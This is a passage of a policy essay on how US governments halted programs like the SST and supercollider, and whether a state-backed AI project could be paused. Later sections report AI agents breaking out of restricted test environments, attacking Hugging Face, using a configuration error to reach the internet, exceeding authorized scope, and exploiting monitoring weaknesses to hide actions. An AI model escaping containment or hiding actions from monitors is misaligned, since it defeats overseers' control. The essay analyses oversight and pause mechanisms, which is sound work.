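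A new president may find it easier to end a program, without being any wiser than the last, because he hasn't promised it to anyone. Kennedy, for example, had not promised anyone a nuclear bomber. None of the four programs ended under the president who began it. Large technology projects often outlast the administration that starts them, as *National Projects in Civilian Technology* (1984) points out in a comparison of the SST with nuclear power, synthetic fuels and the supercomputer.

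But presidents did not always turn against projects they inherited. Nixon defended the SST to the end, and Clinton asked for more money for the collider. Past spending did not reliably protect programs either. The collider ended after about $2 billion had been spent, while the station's supporters kept winning as its cost grew.

### The programs that survived

All four programs ended, and studying only programs that ended can make common features seem like causes. In the defense figures, large overruns are also common among programs that survived, so the collider's cancellation does not show that doubling in price is enough to end a program. No similar figures exist for bad reviews, doubtful value or available substitutes, so nobody knows what share of programs with those weaknesses the government stops.

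Choosing which programs to count can also mislead in the other direction. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study found that few federal agencies ever died, but David Lewis's *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality* (2002) argues that counting only agencies in the cabinet departments could make death look rarer than it is. The four halts have the opposite bias because they were large and famous. The government ends many smaller projects with little argument, and budget or leadership may matter more for those.

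Looking at earlier attempts to end the same programs corrects some of this bias. The nuclear aircraft survived a cancellation in 1953, the SST won easily in the Senate in 1969, and the collider survived a House vote to end it in 1992. One can compare each failed attempt with the later successful one and ask what changed. The space station, the European accelerator and chemical weapons add comparisons with programs that continued. These comparisons are more informative than the four endings alone, but they are not experiments, and in most of them several things differed at once.

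The comparison also has six candidate causes but only four programs, so many different rankings of the causes would fit the table. The most secure conclusions are negative ones, because one clear case can establish them. For example, a program can end despite a supportive president or a strong constituency.

All four decisions also came from one country, the United States, where Congress can refuse to fund a project the president wants. Britain and France kept building Concorde despite many of the problems that ended its American competitor, so even strong evidence of noise and poor sales prospects does not lead every government to stop.

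## Who could stop a state-backed AI project, and how fast

A government could build frontier AI in its own laboratory, pay a company to build it, or share a laboratory with other governments. The choice determines who can order a halt and how. By the end of 2026 the United States and Europe had programs that resembled each arrangement, though all were far smaller than the leading AI companies.

### A government laboratory

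The nearest American example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform, and to train scientific models and AI agents on it. Genesis focuses more on using AI in research than on building the most capable general model, so it fits the definition of a state-backed AI project only loosely.

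The energy secretary could stop a training run fastest, because the order makes the secretary responsible for the platform. The president could revoke the order by signing another. Neither step would cancel money Congress has already granted, because the Impoundment Control Act protects it. Congress could end the work by denying the next appropriation, since the order applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

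The order contains no procedure for a pause. The secretary must report each year on the platform's capabilities, users, partnerships and scientific results, but need not report dangers. No finding would automatically stop the work.

By late November 2026, Congress had restrained Genesis but not stopped it. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. The Senate Appropriations Committee had proposed at most about $468 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices. A continuing resolution, due to expire on 11 December, kept the department's funding at the previous year's level. About 15 agencies had together committed more than $5 billion, so refusing one department's request would not have ended the program.

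### A company under contract

Genesis also relies on outside partners, and the order requires the energy secretary to write standard agreements for them that cover who owns the results. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that teams typically keep their inventions while the government gets the right to use them. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a similar effort in February, a competition to fund one project to train a frontier model.

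A standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules, already lets an agency order a contractor to stop all or part of its work for 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees. Before the time runs out, the agency must either cancel the stop order or terminate the work. Another clause lets the government end a contract for its own convenience, but it must pay the contractor's costs and a reasonable profit on the work already done. Many research partnerships fall outside these rules and have only the stopping terms the parties negotiated.

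An agency could issue a stop-work order within a day, without asking Congress. But the order would cover only the work the government was buying. The company could continue the project with its own money unless the contract said otherwise.

### A joint project of several states

On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a planned non-profit laboratory. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the governments will form a consortium that will pool computing capacity and be the laboratory's shareholder, while the laboratory will hire researchers, choose projects and allocate computing time. Both bodies were still in preparation at the launch, and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* gives 2027 as the start of operations.

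The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* describes a similar non-profit that France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI grew out of that plan, it is well behind schedule.

The member states could stop the laboratory by a vote in the consortium or by jointly withdrawing their computing time. One government could probably withdraw only its own share, and the other six could continue. CERN's structure protected the European collider in much the same way. EFAI's founders can still decide whether a halt should require a unanimous vote, a majority vote or a single member's objection.

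Europe's larger computing plans are easier to stop because most of the public money isn't available yet. Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro* describes a plan for up to seven "gigafactories", very large computing centers for AI, with up to €10 billion from the EU and its members and at least €20 billion from private investors. The Commission could commit only about €1 billion of its €5 billion share. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which member states are still negotiating, so they could use those talks to cut back the plan before the first centers open in 2028.

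### What private money changes

Boeing gave up its supersonic airliner when the government stopped paying, because hardly anyone else wanted to finance it. A frontier AI company has other customers and investors, so losing a government contract might only slow it down. It would also keep its staff and, under terms like those in Genesis, its inventions. To stop the company outright, a government would need a law, a court order or control of something the company could not easily replace, such as the computing site or the trained model.

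Industry has pledged $2.5 billion to Genesis, much of it in computing time and access to models. The pledge is more than five times the Senate committee's figure, but this comparison exaggerates industry's role because much of the pledge isn't cash and the committee's figure covers only one year in three offices. Donated computing could soften a budget cut, but Congress would still control the pay of the federal laboratory staff who use it.

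EFAI would depend on its private partners even more. The French government values the resources for the project's first phase at just over €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, are to provide €800 million of that over five years. The governments are considering adding 100 million hours of processor time a year, equal to about 11,400 processors running around the clock. The companies could cripple the project by leaving, without a vote by the member states. But governments that had worked to attract these companies might hesitate to order a halt that would drive them away.

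### The White House accord and what followed

In late 2026 the American government made several new arrangements for overseeing AI companies, but none gave it the power to stop a company. On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

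In the one-page AI Responsibility Accord, each company promises to control its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If an auditor found a dangerous model, the board committee would have to make sure the company fixed the problem, but the government could not use the accord to stop the training.

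On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a policy group, not a laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. RedState, a conservative outlet, reports in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the group used its first meeting to ask the president's science advisory council to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Clayton had already rejected a pause in an interview on 30 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

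The Force's report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. The president's next budget request is due the same day, so the report will probably come too late to influence it.

Other agencies followed in November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a Justice Department group that will coordinate cases involving the misuse of AI. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but existing programs and company partnerships were to continue "uninterrupted", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

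Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would put many of the accord's principles into law. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs had filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development. Companies that agreed among themselves to stop could face the same accusation, so they have a reason to prefer a government order.

### Four old routes for a new project

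Suppose that in 2027 the Department of Energy owns a large computing site where a company is training a frontier model under contract. Congress and private investors each pay half the cost. Officials then learn that the model may be seriously dangerous. They could try to stop the project in any of the ways that worked between 1961 and 1993.

Kennedy left the nuclear aircraft out of his budget and sent termination notices before Congress had voted. With the AI project, the department could end this company's contract, but under the 1974 law it would generally still have to spend the money Congress had already granted on the same purpose, perhaps with another company. Kennedy had also just taken office, and the next president isn't due to do so until January 2029.

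Nixon's route would be the easiest to start. The energy secretary could ask for a review and issue a stop-work order the same day, and a short delay to investigate a danger would more likely be lawful than one based on policy. The route would fail once reviewers considered the project's uses. Officials struggled to name a use for biological weapons, but even Genesis, a much more modest program, has projects in energy, health and national security. Reviewers would more likely recommend keeping the technology under new restrictions, as Nixon's reviewers did with chemical weapons.

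Public evidence ended the supersonic transport program. Secrecy would block this route for the AI project, because the company and the department could keep the most worrying test results to themselves. That secrecy might fail, though. According to Crowell & Moring, break-ins by AI agents had already increased public concern and helped prompt a wave of state laws.

The collider's opponents forced a floor vote on an expensive project when Congress wanted savings. Today the House Rules Committee could block such a vote, because it has to approve the amendment in advance. If the vote took place, the AI project might have more defenders than the collider did. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in Genesis's first year, and MeriTalk reports that they cover all 50 states. A project spread that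 widely would be more like the space station, which Congress kept. Price would also be a weaker argument for cancellation, because investors would be paying half.

Even if Congress cut off the funding, the company might take its copy of the model and finish training it elsewhere. This problem did not arise in any of the four historical cases. General Electric, for example, could not have kept building a nuclear bomber for other customers.

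### How much changes while a government decides

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), put the doubling time at roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months under a stricter standard that requires the model to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half. The institute's figure is more independent because Anthropic builds these models.

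Growth over a given period is 2 raised to the number of doublings in that period. Nixon's review took 181 days. With a doubling time of four months, that is about 1.5 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 2.8.

The table also shows two doubling times from METR, the nonprofit research group behind the measure. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. METR later lowered some recent measurements by up to 20 percent, so 89 days may be too short.

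| Decision | Days | Growth if doubling takes 196 days | Four months | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's inauguration to his defense message | 67 | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Biological weapons review | 181 | 1.9-fold | 2.8-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Supersonic transport, December 1969 to March 1971 | 462 | 5-fold | 14-fold | 37-fold |

The government was slower than these periods suggest. Proxmire had opposed the supersonic transport for years before December 1969. York described the nuclear aircraft's weaknesses in July 1959, about 20 months before Kennedy acted. That would be long enough for a 32-fold increase at the four-month doubling rate. The collider lasted about 16 months after the House first voted to end it, long enough for a 16-fold increase at the same rate.

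A normal budget cycle would also be slow. The eight months between the president's request in February and the new fiscal year in October are long enough for a fourfold increase, and the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days are long enough for about one doubling.

A model that can complete tasks four times as long isn't necessarily four times as dangerous, because danger also depends on the model's particular skills, the systems it can reach and the strength of its safeguards. The rate describes the best models across the industry, so a single project might advance faster or slower.

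The longest measurements are unreliable too. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned against trusting values above 16 hours measured with its current tasks. If a model's time horizon grew fourteen-fold from 16 hours, it would reach about 224 hours, or more than five working weeks, and METR could not currently confirm such a result.

The calculation is still useful for planning a review. If training continues while officials study a model, the project may have replaced that model by the time they finish their report.

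### Stopping before the review

Laird avoided a version of this problem in 1969 by stopping production of biological agents until the review was over. An AI project could likewise stop training when a review begins and not resume until it ends, although foreign rivals and private companies would keep advancing. Laird gave his order 79 days into the review. At the four-month rate, task length would have grown by more than half in that time, so an AI project would do better to stop on the first day.

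An energy secretary could forbid new training while the staff tested the existing model and kept the computers ready, just as Laird left the production plant in place.

An AI pause would have to cover more than Laird's did, because a trained model does not decay as biological agents do, and people can go on using or copying it. If the danger came from the existing model, the order would have to restrict access to it as well as stop further training. Idle computers and staff would cost far more than a few months without new biological agents, so the project's defenders would have a good argument for restarting early.

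The legal authority for a pause also has to last as long as the review. Laird's pause lasted 102 days, so a standard 90-day stop-work order would have run out before Nixon decided. Unless the contractor agreed to an extension, the government would have had to restart or terminate the work without his decision. A contract for a frontier model could allow a longer stop, set the payment for standby in advance and forbid the company from continuing the same training elsewhere. It could also make restarting depend on a test result as well as on finishing the review.

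The contract should also specify what happens if the review runs late. If work resumes automatically, people who want to continue can get their way by delaying the review, but if the energy secretary or the member states must approve a restart, delay prolongs the pause. The energy secretary could write such a rule into Genesis's partnership agreements, and EFAI's founders could include it in the laboratory's statutes before they hire anyone.

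## Whether these cases suggest that a state-backed AI project would pause

Even if a government writes good stopping rules into its contracts, it has to be willing to use them. AI policy researchers disagree about whether history gives any reason to expect that it would be, and the four US cases give some support to both views.

### The hopeful reading

The United States ended three of the four programs after spending roughly a billion dollars or more on each. It did so despite foreign competition and the objections of large companies, powerful senators and, in two cases, the president. None of the four technologies had caused a major disaster first. A government that ended programs over noise, cost or doubtful usefulness might well stop an AI project that its own experts thought could escape control.

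Governments have also halted programs besides these four. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, lists dozens of technologies that states delayed or dropped. He counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. His list also includes an early state-backed AI project. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a ten-year program to develop "machines that think", then dropped it in the early 1990s and moved the money to more applied computing.

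Maas believes people underrate this record because machines that nobody built leave little trace. When people remember one, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't apply to the nuclear aircraft or the biological weapons. Officials wrote down their doubts about the usefulness of both before anyone decided to stop, so those doubts didn't come from hindsight. Maas attributes the end of the nuclear aircraft to risk and cost, but leaves out the missiles that could do its job.

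In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that restraint doesn't require a miraculous world treaty. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand, even though no treaty forbids it, because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. Similarly, if a certain kind of AI would probably ruin whoever built it, a government that understood this would have little reason to build it.

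A joint project would add one more reason to hope for a pause, because governments building AI together could slow down without losing a race to one another.

### The skeptical reading

The halted programs had little value to the people who stopped them, or had substitutes, or both. The collider is a partial exception, but nobody thought the country's safety depended on it. The same improvement can make an AI system both more useful and more dangerous. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in the autumn OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. The skill that made the agents hard to contain also helped fix software that many companies rely on.

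Herbert York could tell the Pentagon that a nuclear-powered bomber would be worse than the bombers it already had. Officials in charge of a frontier AI project would more likely hear that their newest model was both the best and the most worrying yet.

None of the four programs ended because it crossed a danger threshold that someone had set in advance. Kennedy's list of dangers that could justify ending the supersonic transport came closest to such a threshold, but Nixon continued the program despite the list.

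Maas thinks past restraint came more easily when the payoff was distant and uncertain and nothing along the way was profitable, when one institution owned the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI. A state-backed project might put the work under one institution, but it would still produce useful models at every stage, whereas the nuclear aircraft program spent 15 years without producing an airplane.

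Opponents of a long pause could also argue that it would lead to deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that if safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would greatly lengthen human life, people who die during a pause lose that chance. He concluded that people alive today would gain from a pause of a few years at most. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, replies in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that about 0.75 percent of people die each year, so even on Bostrom's reasoning a pause is worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. He thinks safety research could achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Whichever of them is right, people who wanted to restart an AI project would have a humanitarian argument that nobody could have made for a nuclear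 bomber.

### Whether biological weapons worked

Biological weapons look like the best answer to the skeptics, because the American program had just come to fruition when Nixon ended it. Grace includes them among valuable technologies that the world has held back, but adds that "maybe these just aren't useful".

The biological weapons worked in the sense that the Army could grow and store agents that made people ill, but officials never found a clear military use for them, though they had found one for chemical weapons. The claim that a state gave up a weapon it valued is therefore mostly wrong.

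The Soviet case complicates this conclusion because Soviet leaders thought biological weapons were worth the labor of tens of thousands of people. A weapon's usefulness was therefore partly a matter of judgment. An American government might decide that an AI system it could not reliably control was useless to its armed forces, even if a rival disagreed. Someone in Laird's position would have to raise the question before the armed forces came to depend on the system.

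### Technologies that were worth a great deal

If the four programs had little value, technologies that promised a lot are a fairer test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. None of the four halts clearly qualifies. The supersonic transport comes closest, because its noise and exhaust would have affected people who never flew on it, but its sponsors were unlikely to profit anyway. The collider promised discoveries, but Congress ended it to save money.

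AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* covers three cases that fit better. Rick Korzekwa wrote it from case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger.

- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the planet, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have largely prevented even the research.
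- Many countries have blocked or slowed nuclear power. In the United States, safety oversight made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner. Researchers held the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Korzekwa thinks social norms explain much of the restraint, especially where regulators could enforce them. People also blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but give them little credit for approving something that goes well, so regulators tend to be cautious even when caution does enormous harm. A government could use that tendency by giving the power to stop an AI project to an agency that gains nothing from the project. Under the Genesis Mission, however, the energy secretary runs the platform and would also be the first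 person able to halt work on it.

Korzekwa cautions that AI differs from these cases in several ways. The benefits of geoengineering would be spread across the world, so any one company or state would gain only part of the total. He expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily. Scientists discouraged work on geoengineering when the field was small, but many people have already built careers in AI. Inspectors can recognize a half-built nuclear plant, but may struggle to tell whether a data center is training a new model or updating a search engine. He also warns that if a single AI system could cause a global disaster, even rules as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

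Another difference is that in these cases governments, scientists or ethics boards mostly restrained somebody else. A government that halted its own AI project would be giving up benefits it expected for itself and admitting that it had funded something dangerous.

### One project and the rival that remains

Merging AI projects can make a pause easier, depending on which rival the merger removes. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers a single Western effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Developers would have less reason to rush without a competing Western project. Pooling their computing power might also lengthen the American lead over China, leaving more time to stop at a dangerous moment.

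But China might respond by speeding up its own work. A government would also find it politically harder to pause a project it had justified to the public as a way to beat China, even with a longer lead. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure how these effects balance, though they lean against a single project because it would concentrate so much power.

The history of the supersonic transport partly supports the worry that a project's founding purpose is hard to abandon. The aim of competing with Concorde outlasted Kennedy, but Congress could drop it because Concorde looked like a bad investment. Chinese progress in AI would have to look similarly unrewarding before American officials stopped caring about it.

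Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a wider project with nine founding countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. All members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the paper, thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time "could be hugely valuable". The project's data centers would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could access.

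This design would make stopping easier than CERN's structure did, but MacAskill mainly intends the kill switches to prevent the United States from seizing the project. The voting rules would help less with a pause, because the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and most decisions would need only a simple majority. MacAskill's examples of decisions that need broader agreement include releasing a model but not halting its training, so the United States could apparently order or refuse a pause alone. If it refused, its partners could do little unless one founder could use a kill switch without the others.

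MacAskill would encourage China to join, but leaves it out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it. The rival that worries Washington most would therefore start outside the project. Similarly, the European laboratory launched in December 2026 brings together seven governments that were hardly racing one another and leaves out both the United States and China.

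### When two rivals might both hold back

Carlsmith argues that rivalry between two countries does not have to end in a race. In his example, a country faces a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly.

Suppose each country values extinction at 0 and a world led by its own side at 1. If its rival is racing, racing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth at most 0.4, so the country should race. If its rival is holding back, racing is still worth 0.5, while holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared world that would follow. Holding back is then the better choice if the shared world is worth more than about 0.56. If both countries value the shared world that highly, each does best by copying the other.

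The result changes if leaders think the danger is small. Suppose they put the chance of extinction at 2 percent if they race and 1 percent if both sides wait. Holding back would then make sense only if they valued a shared world at least about 99 percent as much as victory. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government may race no matter what its rival does if it doubts the danger. The decision therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about the danger and whether they think the other side believes it too.

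### The company pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work after AI agents got into outside computer systems during tests and training. These decisions are the most direct evidence of what developers do when a frontier model alarms them, although they were made by companies rather than governments.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the August pause to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber danger in OpenAI's safety rules. The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

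| OpenAI's pause | What stopped | How long | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, models meant for release | Reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward | Two weeks | More secure research environments, attempts to break them, and wider monitoring |
| August, largest planned run | That run, while smaller training and tests continued | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to check the model's behavior and the safeguards |
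| September, most capable models | Reinforcement learning and use inside the company | 11 days, until 1 October | Escape tests by AI agents, repairs, and a ban on internet access |

OpenAI gave the 28 August date in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and The Tribune reported the September restart in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pauses were disruptive. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

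Unlike the four government halts, the August pause had a danger threshold set in advance. But the Hugging Face attack happened at about the same time, so the threshold may not have been enough by itself to cause the pause. It also did not keep the model off the market. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported the start of its release two days later. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers but sold the rest.

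OpenAI treated the next model differently. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. A model that exceeds its instructions is both more dangerous and a worse product, whereas one that obeys but is very good at breaking into computers is both dangerous and valuable. Grace's argument about eating sand therefore applies fairly well to the first kind of model and poorly to the second. Shelving a release also keeps a model from customers but does not necessarily stop the company from developing it.

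Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In February it had withdrawn a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that, under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

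Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, then paused some of its work six months later. The two decisions are consistent if a company's willingness to pause depends on the pause's length and scope. A company can stop part of its training for a few weeks without falling far behind. At the four-month doubling rate, the length of task that the best models can handle grows by only about 6 percent in 11 days, but by nearly 80 percent in the 102 days that Laird's pause lasted. Even during the August pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, described an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly because others were developing the same technology (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

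OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. On 22 October, METR and another outside safety group, Redwood Research, reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, and training had resumed three weeks before the report.

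A state-backed project could probably pause for longer, because it would not lose customers to competitors while it waited. But it might also find it easier to avoid pausing. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, whereas a government could classify the same incidents. In the supersonic transport case, unfavorable findings changed few votes until the public heard about them, which suggests that secrecy could make a pause less likely.

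### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has shown no interest in a general slowdown. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he told other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also quotes him as saying the technology is "almost completely good" but has bad elements that need careful management. In terms of Carlsmith's example, he sounds like a leader who thinks the danger is low, and such a leader would race even if China offered to wait.

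His government is nevertheless talking to China about AI safety. In September the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the talks would also cover best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

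Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent added that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. China's official news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety but mentions no limit on the models either country may train. Requiring humans to take part in military decisions restricts how armed forces use a model, but doesn't stop developers from making it more capable.

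The two governments also remain open competitors. On the day of the meeting, a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. If the restrictions extend the American lead, they could give Washington more time to pause. But a president would have to be willing to give up some of that lead, and Trump talks about it as something to protect.

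The incident channel is more promising than it may look, because two governments with a working channel could at least tell each other when they had stopped. Without being told, American intelligence took about two years to suspect that the Soviet Union had cancelled its nuclear aircraft. Getting the other side to believe the message is harder. Many Soviet officials thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a hoax. Carlsmith thinks chips could help with verification, because frontier training needs a great many of them and they come from a very specific supply chain. Inspectors could count large data centers more easily than they could find a hidden vial of anthrax, though they would still have to work out what the computers were doing.

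### Which pauses are likely

A short pause after a visible incident looks fairly likely in a state-backed AI project. Laird stopped biological production within months of becoming defense secretary, and two AI companies stopped parts of their work in 2026. In both cases the people in charge could give the order themselves, and they gave up much less by stopping than they would have by ending the program.

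A pause of many months is much less likely if tests predict danger from a model that still obeys and does valuable work. None of the four halts or the company pauses happened in that situation. Congress canceled the collider, which shows that it will give up something valuable to save money, but members did not think the United States would be threatened if Europe built one first. Many officials do think it would be threatened if China built advanced AI first. They could change their minds after a serious accident, or if Chinese leaders showed that they were willing to wait, but the autumn's diplomacy had not changed their view.

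Carlsmith expects a series of checks to work better than one long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before continuing. This is closer to what companies already do, and officials wouldn't have to win the whole argument at once. But people under competitive pressure can lower the standard, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge. A law or treaty would be harder to change than a company's policy. The Biological Weapons Convention helped keep the United States from restarting its biological weapons program when officials believed Moscow was cheating.
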